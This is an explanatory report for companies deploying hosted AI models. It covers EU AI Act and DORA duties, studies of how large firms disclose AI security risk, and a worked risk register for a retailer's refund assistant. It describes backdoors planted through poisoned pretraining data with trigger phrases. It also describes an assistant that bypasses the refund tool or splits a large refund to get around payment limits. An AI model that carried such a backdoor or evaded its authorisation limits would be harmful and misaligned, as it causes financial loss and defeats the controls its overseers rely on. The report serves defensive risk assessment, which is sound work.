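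Some of this information may never reach the retailer. Schnurr proposes letting suppliers show especially sensitive material, such as details of data sourcing or security weaknesses, to regulators instead of customers, but notes that Article 25(4) provides no legal basis for this yet. If the Commission allowed it, the retailer could record that a regulator had received the evidence, but not that the evidence was satisfactory unless the regulator said so.

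### What deployers must report and keep

Deployers must also supply information. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions, monitor how the system operates and assign competent people to oversee it. If a deployer has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents immediately.

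These reports could help other customers. If one deployer reported that an applicant-ranking tool always favoured applications containing an odd phrase, the provider could investigate and find a backdoor. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to believe its system breaks the rules must correct the problem and, where applicable, inform the deployers. A deployer can list these notices, like other supplier notices, as a source of alerts but not as a preventive measure.

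Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control those logs. If someone later identifies a trigger phrase, the deployer can search the logs to find out whether anyone used it. A deployer may not have access to logs held by the model's host, so a company that builds its own tool should record the prompts and answers itself, with suitable protection for personal data.

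### DORA: stronger rights for banks

Financial firms already have broader rights against their technology suppliers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It covers ongoing digital services from outside companies, so it probably covers hosted models, whether or not the AI Act classes their use as high-risk.

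Under Article 28 of DORA, a bank that outsources technology remains fully responsible for complying with financial law. Some of the bank's rights and duties under DORA apply only when a service supports a *critical or important function*, meaning one whose failure would seriously harm the bank's finances, services or compliance with the law. An assistant that approves payments is more likely to support such a function than one that answers questions about opening hours. The table applies the main rules to a bank that uses a hosted model for payments.

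| DORA rule | What the bank gets or must do | Limit for poisoning and weight theft |
|---|---|---|
| Register of suppliers, Article 28(3) | It records its contract with the host and important subcontractors | A developer that only supplied the finished model might not count as a subcontractor |
| Contract terms, Article 30 | The host must help when an incident affects the service | A theft of weights might leave the service unaffected |
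| Audit rights, Article 30(3) | The bank, its auditor or its regulator can inspect the host | The right concerns the contracted service, which may not include training |
| Exit plan, Article 28(8) | It must be able to move to another supplier or bring the work in-house | The replacement model may also have a backdoor |

A bank may use an outside service for a critical function only if the contract includes these terms, so a model provider that wants the bank's business has to offer them. The bank must decide how often to audit and what to examine. Within limits, it can share an audit with other customers or rely on the supplier's certificates. A certificate may not cover how the model was trained, which is the same problem a retailer has with a SOC 2 report that leaves out training.

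DORA also lets EU authorities supervise the suppliers the financial sector depends on most. The authorities chose these suppliers using registers that financial firms keep, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* reports that they named 19 companies in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. All three sell access to AI models, but the list did not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

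The supervision began in 2026 with about 30 supervisors for the 19 companies, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. It includes yearly risk analyses and on-site inspections. Other companies can apply for designation. Designation does not reduce a bank's own responsibility, so "supervised under DORA" is not a sufficient control in its risk register.

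How DORA applies depends on how the bank buys the model. If the bank rents Claude through AWS, its supplier is under direct EU supervision, but AWS did not train the model. If it buys from Anthropic, it can negotiate audits of training and weight security in its contract with the developer, but Anthropic is not under the same direct supervision. Neither the supervisors nor any bank appears to have published an inspection of a developer's training data or its protection of weights. The evidence so far shows that DORA covers large hosting companies, but not that it lets banks see how developers prevent poisoning or theft.

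The retailer has no rights under DORA, but it can ask for similar terms. A provider that already serves banks will probably have standard clauses on incident notices, audits and exit, which the retailer could request instead of writing its own. The retailer should also ask to be told if the model's weights are stolen, even if the service keeps running, and if the developer learns that it trained the model on poisoned data, because the standard clauses may not cover these events.

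## What large companies disclose about AI security risk

Two linked studies, led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, offer partial evidence on whether deployers see AI security as their own responsibility. In the first, experts rated who is responsible for addressing each of 24 AI risks. In the second, the researchers searched the public documents of 200 large companies for acknowledgements of the same risks. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded both studies and reviewed their design, but the researchers say the bank did not influence the results.

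### How experts rated responsibility

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's answers in between. The team recruited 272 experts from 37 countries through email invitations, referrals, professional networks and a public sign-up form. Each expert needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. Of the 826 people invited directly or by referral, 163 (20%) completed the survey. People who volunteer for such a study may worry about AI more than other experts do. About 45% of those who named a type of employer worked at universities and 17% at companies, so the panel probably included few people whose job involves buying AI models.

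The first round took place in September 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and 103 of them listed AI security among their areas. In October and November, the experts saw how others had rated each risk, read anonymous comments and could change their own answers. In total, 214 experts completed all three rounds.

Experts rated responsibility from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible"). They had to combine in one number whether a party should lead the effort, whether it has the skills and resources, and how much it contributes to the harm. A rating of 4 could therefore describe a party with a strong duty and little ability to act, or the reverse. The experts did not rate who should verify that a safeguard works.

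For AI security vulnerabilities, the average rating was 4.7 for developers of general-purpose models, 4.6 for developers of specialised AI systems, 4.4 for infrastructure providers and 4.3 for deployers. Infrastructure providers include both cloud companies and data suppliers, although the researchers acknowledge that the two have different responsibilities.

The experts clearly thought deployers could not leave AI security to developers. But the category covers any weakness in AI systems, development tools or hardware that an attacker can exploit. It includes both poisoned pretraining data, which only the developer and its suppliers can prevent, and a refund tool with too many permissions, which the retailer can fix, so the 4.3 for deployers doesn't mean that the experts hold them responsible for poisoning.

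### Why some experts put deployers first

One expert, who had worked for a deployer, argued that deployers are primarily responsible for privacy. The deployer decides what data to collect, which parts to remove before sending it to a model, how long to keep it and which suppliers to use. It is also the only party with a direct relationship with users. In this view, the developer and host have secondary duties because they don't control what the deployer sends them.

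The Fireworks breach supports much of this argument, because Cursor could have removed the passwords from its session records before sharing them. But the expert also listed contract terms such as "zero retention" as a means of control for deployers. Fireworks had made Notion such a promise, and attackers still took Notion users' transcripts.

Another expert rejected what they called the consensus that model developers are primarily responsible for security. They argued that the vulnerability is in the AI system around the model ("The model is not where the vulnerability is") and that no system can be expected to secure itself. They added that it is hard to hold even ordinary software vendors responsible for flaws in their products. Under this argument, a developer that runs its own model as a service would count as a deployer, so companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would keep some of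 the responsibility.

This reasoning works well for prompt injection. A third expert pointed out that models process administrators' and users' text the same way, so protection has to come from safeguards outside the model, which are also fallible. The reasoning works much less well for a backdoor, because a backdoor is in the model. The retailer can cap the refunds that a backdoored model issues, but it cannot remove the backdoor from a hosted model.

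Saeri and colleagues published only a selection of comments, so it is unclear how many experts put deployers first. They describe disagreement about responsibility as largely a matter of values, such as how much blame belongs to the party closest to the harm, so more data would not settle it.

### What counted as an acknowledgement

For the second study, in *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) selected the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value in December 2025 and another 100 at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek were not in the sample because they were not publicly listed.

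The researchers collected 539 documents, mostly in January and February 2026. These included an annual report from every company, plus sustainability reports, AI principles and corporate policies. In June they invited the companies to correct any errors, and 16 responded. The study therefore predates the Fireworks breach.

Software searched the documents for 165 terms, including "data poisoning", "model extraction" and "prompt injection". A language model then judged whether each passage acknowledged a risk, and a human reviewer checked the result for every company and every risk. In a test on 500 passages, the model agreed with human coders more closely than the humans agreed with one another. The human coders sometimes agreed only moderately, so the coding depends partly on judgement.

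The study counted a company as acknowledging a risk if it publicly recognised that the risk exists or is relevant, even if it described no response. This bar was low enough that IBM met it by defining a prompt injection attack. Meta met it by warning investors that its AI work exposes it to prompt injection and to the compromise of its model weights. The two counted equally, although only Meta was describing a threat to its own business.

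Some relevant statements fall into other categories. PepsiCo's warning that criminals may use AI to write better malware, for example, counts under "weapons and cyberattacks", a risk that 35 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged. That figure concerns attackers who use AI and doesn't measure the security of the companies' own AI systems. The researchers also excluded model cards, so a developer's backdoor tests would not be counted if it described them only in a model card.

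### Disclosure by developers and deployers

Fifteen of the 100 largest companies acknowledged AI security vulnerabilities. Among the 1,000 largest, an estimated 2.4% did (95% confidence interval: 1.5% to 6.4%). Each company in the random sample of the other 900 represents nine companies, so the estimate implies that only one sampled company acknowledged the risk, since (15 + 9) / 1,000 = 2.4%. A second would have raised the estimate to 3.3%.

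The table compares the experts' ratings with the companies' disclosures. The percentages are the share of companies in each role that acknowledged AI security vulnerabilities, and a company can have several roles. The middle column needs no interval because the researchers examined all 100 companies.

| Role | Experts' average responsibility rating (1–5) | Acknowledged the risk, 100 largest companies | Estimate for the 1,000 largest (95% interval) |
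|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of general-purpose models | 4.7 | 9 of 13 (69%) | 29.0% (29.0–100%) |
| Developer of specialised AI | 4.6 | 13 of 53 (25%) | 3.7% (3.7–11.4%) |
| Infrastructure provider | 4.4 | 10 of 25 (40%) | 10.3% (10.3–38.1%) |
| Deployer | 4.3 | 15 of 96 (16%) | 2.6% (1.7–7.1%) |

The 29% estimate for general-purpose developers is nearly useless, because the random sample contained only two of them and the interval extends to 100%. The 16% figure for deployers is also misleading, because most large developers also use AI in their own business and so count as deployers. Nine of the 15 companies that acknowledged the risk develop general-purpose models. Of the other 87 companies, nearly all deployers, only six (7%) acknowledged the risk.

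Of the 100 largest companies in the study's list, 36 only deploy AI, which makes them the most similar to the retailer. Two of the 36, Mastercard and the energy equipment maker GE Vernova, acknowledged the risk. Mastercard described data poisoning as a possible cause of errors.

Companies in more vulnerable industries acknowledged the risk more often, though most still did not. Among the 100 largest companies, 26% of those in industries that the Delphi experts rated extremely vulnerable to AI security problems acknowledged the risk, compared with 6% of those in moderately vulnerable industries. The experts rated finance and the information sector, which includes software and telecoms, as extremely vulnerable. Eight of the 18 information companies acknowledged the risk, but only two of the 21 financial companies did. In trade, transport and utilities, which includes retailers, two of the eight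 companies did.

### What the gap can mean

Experts gave deployers a high responsibility rating, and few deployers mention the risk in public. There are at least three possible reasons.

Some companies may have done nothing about AI security risk, and they would have little reason to feel reassured. The experts put the chance of severe or catastrophic harm from AI security vulnerabilities by 2030 at about 44% if organisations add no AI-specific safeguards. This estimate covers the whole world, and harm could count as severe from $100 million in losses, so the retailer should not use it in its own risk register as the probability of an attack.

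Other companies may have acted without publishing anything. Under DORA, for example, a European bank has to keep a register of its technology suppliers, but it does not have to describe its AI safeguards in its annual report. A company may also cover AI in a general statement about cybersecurity. The researchers counted only statements explicitly linked to AI, so they would have excluded a warning that a supplier's breach could expose customers' data, even though this later happened to Uber.

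The third possibility is that companies rely on their providers, which they might justify by pointing out that experts gave developers the highest rating. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the Delphi study, notes that the public also relies on engineers and manufacturers for safe aircraft. But mandatory standards, enforcement and liability rules put pressure on aviation companies. The researchers consider similar mechanisms for AI new or missing, so a deployer that relies on its provider has less protection than an airline passenger.

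Public documents don't show which of these explanations apply, and several could apply to the same company. Saeri and colleagues similarly point out that when companies disclose nothing, outsiders can't tell those that manage their AI risks well from those that don't manage them at all. A company that acknowledges a risk isn't necessarily acting on it, because it may have mentioned the risk only for appearances.

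Statements about safeguards are no more helpful. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported at least one measure to reduce AI risk, while 68 acknowledged at least one risk, so at least three reported a measure without acknowledging any of the 24 risks. Companies rarely explained which risk a measure addressed, so the researchers abandoned their plan to match measures to risks. Assuming that "human oversight" or "responsible AI" covers data poisoning would be the same mistake as a retailer listing SOC 2 as a control against it.

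The researchers recommend that companies report which AI risks they face and which measures address each one. They compare this to climate reporting, in which a company reports its own emissions separately from those caused by what it buys and sells. A similar division would suit AI security, because a deployer could list the risks it inherits from providers without implying that it controls them or describing its defences in enough detail to help an attacker.

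### What buyers ask for and what they receive

Neither study asked deployers whether they request security evidence from model providers. The company documents contain two relevant examples.

Under GE Vernova's security requirements, published in 2024, suppliers must keep a catalogue of trusted data sources to protect against data poisoning and backdoors. This is a sensible response to a risk that a deployer cannot prevent. But the published requirements don't show whether any model developer has accepted this one, or whether anyone at GE Vernova checks the catalogues. A catalogue that listed a large web crawl as a trusted source would also offer little protection against 250 planted documents.

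In a paper on generative AI, Citigroup complains that most developers do not disclose their training data, so users have to "blindly trust their claims". The researchers classed this as a statement about transparency, so they did not count it in the figures for AI security. The figures may therefore understate how many deployers have noticed that they cannot check their providers.

Buyers can also read what AI companies report voluntarily under the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative. The OECD launched the reporting framework in February 2025, and 24 organisations submitted reports in the first round. According to Saeri and colleagues, reviewers found the answers too general and hard to compare or verify. The May 2026 version has separate questions for model developers, application providers and deployers, but still has none about which safeguard addresses which risk. A retailer could read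 a provider's whole report without learning whether the provider does anything about poisoning.

A provider that follows ISO 42001 should have a more useful document. The standard requires a list of controls with a written reason for including or leaving out each one. The retailer could ask for this list and check it for controls on training data. If the provider has left them out, the retailer would learn more from the stated reason than from a certificate.

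Saeri and colleagues suggest surveys or interviews to find out what companies do in private. The most useful questions for deployers would be about particular threats. For example, a survey could ask whether a deployer requested the provider's backdoor tests, whether it received the method and miss rate or only a general assurance, and whether it bought the model anyway. The answers would show how often deployers rely on a provider because they have seen evidence and how often because the provider refused to share any.

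## A deployer's risk register, worked through

Few companies publicly explain which safeguard addresses which AI risk. A deployer's own risk register has to link every threat to a safeguard, and the deployer can start the register from published lists of AI risks.

### Registers made for deployers

The Deployer AI Risk Register is a free catalogue of 82 risks in seven families, with 61 security sub-risks. Its author, Reddit user Typical-Look-1331, announced it in *Open-source AI security risk register mapped to MITRE ATLAS, OWASP LLM/Agentic Apps*. The announcement describes how the security entries map to other lists, including MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. A company can use these mappings to find threats missing from its own list. The mappings don't show who can prevent a threat, and the announcement mentions no marking for risks outside the deployer's control. A company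 that adopts the catalogue should check for such a marking and add a column if there is none.

The *AI Governance Framework* (2026) is more explicit. Members of FINOS, the Fintech Open Source Foundation, wrote it for banks and other financial firms. Its entry on tampering with the foundation model covers poisoned training data, altered weights and compromised software or chip firmware. The entry warns that customers of hosted models "rely entirely on the integrity and transparency of the model provider", and that strong controls of their own don't remove this exposure. An older version, *Tampering with the foundational model*, called the provider a third-party supplier with the usual supply-chain threats but lacked this warning.

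The warning is part of a long description, so a bank that copies only the titles of risks and mitigations into a spreadsheet will lose it. The framework's separate entry on data poisoning combines causes that different parties can prevent. In one example, fraudsters feed misleading data to a system that keeps learning from new cases. The bank can prevent this by checking the data. In another, an attacker compromises an outside source such as a credit reference agency. A bank needs at least two lines for these, with a different name in each "who can prevent" field.

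FINOS also publishes a catalogue of controls for cloud services, which includes a page called *Model Tampering*. *Model Tampering* describes backdoors that attackers plant at any stage, including through training data. It lists one related control, a programme of quality checks and adversarial testing before deployment. This testing is worthwhile but unlikely to include an unknown trigger, as the retailer's 3,000 test messages showed. FINOS doesn't claim the control is sufficient, but if a bank's software marks a threat as covered once the listed control is in place, the bank's dashboard will show backdoors as covered even though the tests could have missed one.

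FINOS's page on cybersecurity and data protection groups tampering and data poisoning with six other risks, and lists eight mitigations for the whole group, including access control, encryption and firewalls for AI systems. The page doesn't match each mitigation to a risk, and some combinations would make no sense, such as encrypting the bank's stored data to defend against poisoned web pages.

### How a copied scope leaves out a risk

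A threat list written for another purpose may omit inherited risks altogether. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies should expect security failures in applications built on language models and monitor for them continuously. It describes 14 categories of threat and the records that would help detect each one, such as the source and hash of every document the application retrieves. It excludes attacks on training, as well as ordinary software flaws unrelated to the language model.

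This scope makes sense for a paper about monitoring, because an application's logs don't record what happened during training. But it would leave gaps if the retailer used the 14 categories as the list of threats for its register. "Live Data Poisoning" covers manipulated user feedback, poisoned documents and tampering with monitoring data. "Live Model Poisoning" covers compromised updates and model repositories, and "Deployment Model Theft" includes copying a model through its interface. The retailer could complete all three lines carefully and believe it had dealt with poisoning and theft, yet have no line for 250 planted documents in the pretraining data or for a thief who copies the weights from the developer's training systems.

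This omission is harder to spot than false coverage because the missing risks have no lines in the register. A reviewer might check every line against its evidence and find no errors.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang divide a model's life into eight stages, from data collection to maintenance. A scope limited to deployment leaves out at least the first three (data collection, pretraining and post-training). They also consider "poisoning" too vague, since attackers can poison pretraining data, stored documents, tool descriptions, an assistant's memory or monitoring logs. The retailer controls only some of these, so each line should name what the attacker poisons.

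Guidance for organisations that use AI often has a wider scope. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) lists maliciously modified data as a risk both when an organisation collects data and when it builds a model. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* covers AI that departments buy as well as AI they develop. A deployer can still use a narrower list, but should record which stages it excludes and add a line for each.

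### Grading the evidence

The register also needs a consistent way to describe evidence. Four grades are enough for most deployers:

| Grade | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Tested by the deployer | The deployer tried the control and kept the result |
| Independently verified | An outside assessor with access to the control checked it and reported what the check covered |
| Stated by the provider | The provider described a specific control against this threat |
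| None | The deployer has no test, report or statement about a control against this threat |

The grades show who checked a control but not how well. A thorough audit may be better evidence than a careless test by the deployer, so each entry also needs the date and scope of the evidence.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) describes a safety index run by Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company. The index uses risk definitions from NVIDIA and Microsoft and tests models on both harmful and legitimate requests. A good score would be independent evidence that a model refuses harmful requests without refusing too many ordinary ones. That score would not raise the grade of the poisoning entry, because a backdoored model could behave well on every request that lacks the trigger.

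Outside assessors can help where a deployer lacks expertise, independence or access to evidence. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) recommended using them in these cases, and updating their conclusions, in its reply to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC has a commercial interest in this advice, but it is reasonable. To assess inherited risks, an outside assessor would still need the developer's permission.

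Entries for risks inherited from the provider need two grades, one for the provider's preventive measures and one for the deployer's compensating controls. With only one grade, readers could mistake a successful test of the refund cap for a test of the training data.

### An entry for poisoned training data

The three entries below describe the retailer's refund assistant. The names, dates and figures are invented. In this version of the example, the company that developed the model also hosts it.

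| Field | Poisoned training data |
|---|---|
| Risk | An attacker plants a backdoor through the developer's training text, then triggers it to obtain refunds |
| Type | Provider-inherited |
| Who can prevent it | The developer and its data suppliers |
| Evidence on prevention | None. The developer's training summary of March 2026 names a web crawl but describes no check for planted documents |
| Who verified prevention | Nobody |
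| Compensating controls | Software rejects refunds above $100 and stops paying at $5,000 a day. Staff receive an alert after 50 refunds in a day and can switch the assistant off. The retailer tested all four on 3 November 2026 |
| Residual risk | Wrongful refunds of up to $5,000 a day until staff notice, plus leaked order histories and false promises, which the refund limits don't affect. Probability unknown |
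| Who accepts it | The director of customer service, until 1 June 2027 |
| What reopens it | A new model version, a report that a dataset in the summary was poisoned, an unexplained rise in refunds, a new tool or a higher limit |

The grade is "none" because the developer's published summary of its training data doesn't describe a control against poisoning, which "stated by the provider" requires. This is the most debatable choice, since the developer did publish something about the data. The grade would rise to "stated by the provider" if the developer told the retailer that it had scanned the finished model for backdoors, and gave the method and miss rate. An outside assessor who repeated the scan could raise it to "independently verified".

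The retailer's test on 3,000 ordinary messages belongs in a separate entry on ordinary mistakes.

The director of customer service accepts the risk because that department pays for wrongful refunds and can switch the assistant off. The security manager, who understands the threat better, collects the evidence and advises the director. If the security manager also accepted the risk, the person who bears the loss might never hear about it.

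### An entry for theft of the weights

| Field | Theft of the model's weights |
|---|---|
| Risk | A thief copies the weights and uses them to prepare fraud against the assistant, or the developer restricts the service in response |
| Type | Provider-inherited |
| Who can prevent it | The developer, which also hosts the model |
| Evidence on prevention | Stated by the provider for criminal groups, in its security report of August 2026. None for states or sophisticated insiders, whom the report excludes |
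| Who verified prevention | Nobody for the training systems. An auditor examined access to the customer-facing service from July 2025 to June 2026 |
| Compensating controls | The same refund limits, tested on 3 November 2026. Staff processed refunds by hand for a day on 14 September 2026. The retailer has not fine-tuned the model on customers' conversations |
| Residual risk | A fraudster could rehearse messages without leaving a trace in the retailer's logs. The developer might not discover or disclose the theft. Probability unknown |
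| Who accepts it | The director of customer service, until 1 June 2027 |
| What reopens it | News of unauthorised access to the weights, a change in the attackers the developer says it can withstand, or a plan to fine-tune the model |

The auditor's report doesn't justify a grade of "independently verified", because the auditor didn't examine the training systems, which also hold copies of the weights. A thief needs only one copy, so the entry should take the grade of the least-verified place where the weights are stored.

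The retailer can improve this entry through its contract. FINOS's *Legal and Contractual Frameworks for AI Systems* recommends agreeing on security standards, deadlines for reporting breaches and notice of changes to the model. In its cloud catalogue, FINOS requires contracts with model providers to cover breach notices and supply-chain integrity. The contract should define "breach" to include theft of the weights.

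FINOS also advises customers to ask what data the provider used for training, partly to protect themselves against copyright claims. A provider could answer that it had the right to use all its training data. That answer might satisfy the retailer's lawyers, but it would not be evidence about whether the data had been poisoned.

### An entry for an assistant that exceeds its authority

The deployer-controlled entry concerns the assistant's access to the payment system. FINOS's entry on agents that bypass authorisation describes a customer-service agent that should only look up balances but can also use the functions for transferring money. An agent may also combine permitted actions to reach a result that nobody approved.

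If the key held by the retailer's assistant works on the whole payment system, the assistant could send money without using the refund tool, which enforces the limits. The assistant could also split a $600 refund, which the software would reject, into six refunds of $100.

| Field | Assistant exceeds its authority |
|---|---|
| Risk | The assistant pays money outside the refund tool, or splits a large refund to avoid the limit |
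| Type | Deployer-controlled |
| Who can prevent it | The retailer and the software firm that built the assistant |
| Evidence on prevention | Tested by the deployer. On 3 November 2026 the payment system refused all 14 other functions that the tester tried with the assistant's key. It paid six refunds of $100 on one order, so the software firm added a limit of $100 per order. The split refund failed in a second test on 6 November |
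| Who verified prevention | A security engineer at the retailer who had not worked on the assistant |
| Compensating controls | The daily limit, and a weekly comparison of refunds with returned parcels |
| Residual risk | Wrongful refunds within both limits. The tester tried only the functions that existed on 3 November |
| Who accepts it | The director of customer service, until 1 June 2027 |
| What reopens it | A new tool, a change to the key's permissions, a higher limit or an update to the payment system |

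The evidence in this entry is much stronger than in the other two because the tester can list the payment functions, try each one and repeat the test after a fix. The first test also found a fault, which suggests the test was serious.

The other entries depend on this one because they use the refund limits as compensating controls. If a software update let the assistant reach the payment system directly, a backdoor or a rehearsed message could cause losses far above $5,000 a day. A change that reopens this entry should therefore also reopen both inherited entries.

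### Reopening an entry

The retailer can build a review into its process for approving its own changes, such as adding a tool or raising a limit. But it may not know when the provider makes one of the silent changes that FINOS's *Foundation Model Versioning* describes, such as new hidden instructions or computing settings.

A partial solution is *version pinning*, where the deployer selects one fixed version of a model instead of automatically receiving the latest. FINOS's *AI Model Version Pinning* recommends testing each new version before switching, keeping a way to return to the old one, and logging which version handled each transaction. In its cloud catalogue, FINOS requires a new approval whenever the provider's model version changes. That approval would be the natural time to reopen the refund assistant's poisoning entry.

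Pinning gives limited protection against poisoning. If the pinned version already has a backdoor, the retailer will keep it, and returning to an older version helps only if the older one is clean. The retailer also depends on the provider to honour the pin. After an incident, the version log would still let the retailer find every refund that a compromised version had handled.

The inherited entries also need a review date, because the retailer may never hear about the events that should reopen them. The three example entries expire on 1 June 2027, when the director must either accept each risk again or ask for changes.

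### Counting what the register covers

Suppose the retailer's full register has 20 threats. These invented totals show the grade of prevention for each:

| Grade | Deployer-controlled threats | Provider-inherited threats |
|---|---|---|
| Tested by the deployer | 10 | 0 |
| Independently verified | 0 | 2 |
| Stated by the provider | 0 | 3 |
| None | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 8 |

The retailer should report to its managers that it has tested its controls for 10 of the 12 threats it can prevent, and has independent verification for 2 of the 8 it inherits. It could also claim "20 of 20 covered" from the same register, because every line has an entry in the controls column, but for an inherited threat that entry might be only a refund limit or a provider's promise.

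A combined figure of 12 out of 20, or 60%, would be more accurate but could still mislead. The retailer could raise it by dividing the threats it controls into smaller ones. If it split each of those 12 threats in two, it would have tested 20 of 24, and the combined figure would rise to 22 out of 32, or 69%, without anything becoming safer. The figure for inherited threats would still be 2 out of 8.

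Separate figures also clarify the next tasks. The retailer can test its two remaining controls without anyone's permission. For the six inherited threats without verification, it has to request evidence, negotiate for it, reduce the possible harm or accept the risk.

The counts weight every threat equally, so they can't show whether the untested ones are serious. A retailer that had tested ten minor controls and left the payment system's permissions untested would also report 10 out of 12. The report to managers should name the untested threats next to the count.

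### Estimating the loss from a compromised model

An estimate of the possible loss can help the retailer decide how much to spend on compensating controls. The calculation divides probability into two parts:

Expected yearly loss = chance that someone compromises the model in a year × chance that the compromise harms the retailer × size of the loss

All the inputs here are invented. Suppose the chance of a compromise is between 0.1% and 5% a year, the chance that a compromise causes harm is 50%, and the loss without refund limits is $2 million. The lower estimate of the expected loss is 0.001 × 0.5 × $2,000,000 = $1,000 a year, and the upper estimate is 0.05 × 0.5 × $2,000,000 = $50,000 a year.

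With a limit of $5,000 a day, a fraudster would need 20 days to take $100,000. If the retailer is confident that its staff would notice the fraud within 20 days, it can use $100,000 as the largest loss.

| | Loss if the harm occurs | Expected yearly loss at 0.1% | Expected yearly loss at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refund limits | $2,000,000 | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| Refund limits | $100,000 | $50 | $2,500 |

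The limits reduce both estimates by 95%, but the upper estimate is still fifty times the lower one because the retailer knows no more than before about how likely a compromise is. Only evidence about the provider could narrow the range. If an independent assessment gave the retailer good reason to rule out a chance of compromise above 1%, the range with limits would shrink to between $50 and $500.

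The retailer can make some decisions even with a fifty-fold range in its estimate. The limits save between $950 and $47,500 a year, so if they cost $500 a year to run, they are worthwhile across the whole range. If they cost $10,000, they would pay for themselves only if the chance of a compromise were above about 1.05%, and the retailer would have to decide without good evidence of whether it is. The limits also stop losses from ordinary fraud and mistakes, which makes them easier to justify.

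The retailer's 50% chance of harm is also a guess, and allowing for that would widen the range further. If the chance could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, the estimates without limits would run from $200 to $90,000, a 450-fold range.

An expected loss of $2,500 a year can also mislead the director who accepts the risk. The loss would be zero in most years but could be $100,000 in a bad one, and the director might mistake the expected loss for a small regular cost. The register should show both the expected loss and the loss in a bad year.

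### Five applications, one failure

Suppose the retailer later builds four more applications on the same model, for example to answer product questions and approve payments to suppliers. Each of the five applications has its own register, with an entry for a compromised model that gives a maximum loss of $100,000. A manager who reads the registers one at a time will see five moderate risks.

The five entries describe a single event. If the model has a backdoor, all five applications have it at the same moment. With an invented 1% yearly chance of a compromise that causes the full loss, the retailer can compare five applications on one model with five on separate models that fail independently:

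| | Five independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one compromise in a year | 4.9% | 1% |
| Chance that all five applications fail in the same year | 1 in 10 billion | 1% |
| Expected yearly loss | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Loss in the most likely bad year | $100,000 | $500,000 |

The shared model will fail less often, but a failure costs five times as much. The expected loss is the same, so a register that records only expected losses would not show the difference. The $500,000 loss might be more than any single department could accept, in which case the decision belongs to a more senior manager.

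The figure is an upper limit, because an attacker has to get the trigger into each application. This is easy with a public chatbot but harder with a tool that reads only internal documents. An attacker could reach the payment application through suppliers' invoices, which come from outside the company.

Buying models from several providers reduces the shared risk, but the models may be less independent than they appear. Two developers could have trained on the same poisoned web pages, and two hosts could rent servers from the same cloud company. In another reply to the Financial Stability Board, FINOS agreed that relying on outside suppliers, and on a small number of service providers, is a risk for the financial sector. The Fireworks breach showed the same pattern across companies.

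The retailer should keep one entry for the shared model and link it to all five applications. For version pinning, FINOS recommends an inventory that lists each model, its version, and the applications and owners that depend on it. That inventory contains most of the information the entry needs. The entry should also state the combined daily limit ($25,000 if each application could pay out $5,000) and name someone who can switch off all five applications at once.

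A shared entry also prevents double counting of evidence. If an assessor verified one of the developer's controls, five separate registers would show five verified threats, even though the retailer had received only one report.

### Guesses and box-ticking

The loss estimate for poisoning is largely guesswork. Nobody has the data to show that the yearly chance is at least 0.1% or at most 5%, and different guesses would give a different range. The poisoning entry should therefore keep "probability unknown" in its residual risk field, with the estimate next to it as a calculation from stated assumptions.

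The calculation is still useful if the retailer checks whether its decision would change within the range, as with the $500 and $10,000 limits. It becomes harmful when the range is replaced with a single number. The ordinary average of $50 and $2,500 is $1,275, while the geometric mean, which some analysts prefer for wide ranges, is about $354. The retailer has no evidence to favour either, and both look more precise than the original guesses. The retailer also shouldn't use such estimates to rank poisoning against risks with good data, such as stolen parcels.

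The other common objection is that registers encourage people to fill in boxes instead of improving security. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI risk management falls short in implementation despite apparent consensus. A long catalogue can make this worse. The Deployer AI Risk Register lists 143 risks and sub-risks. If the retailer completed the seven fields on prevention, evidence, verification, compensating controls, residual risk, acceptance and reopening for each one, it would fill in about 1,000 cells, and its staff would probably copy and paste many of them.

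A small deployer would do better to use the catalogue to look for missing threats and write full entries only for threats that could cause serious losses. It should also accept "none" and "nobody" as complete answers. If managers reward departments for the number of threats marked as covered, employees will have a reason to record a provider's vague promise as evidence.

AIUC proposes that assurance for important uses of AI should lead to a documented conclusion about the particular deployment, after which an accountable person decides whether to start or continue it. For the refund assistant, the director would have to read the three entries and decide whether to keep the assistant running, lower the limits or switch it off. If nobody uses the register to make such a decision, keeping it probably only satisfies a formal requirement.

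The retailer can also check its register by sampling it. Every few months, someone who didn't write the entries could choose three at random, repeat one test from each and look for the evidence each entry cites. For the excess authority entry, they would try the split refund again. For the poisoning entry, they would test the refund limits and read the developer's latest training summary, and leave the grade at "none" unless the developer had described a control against planted documents.
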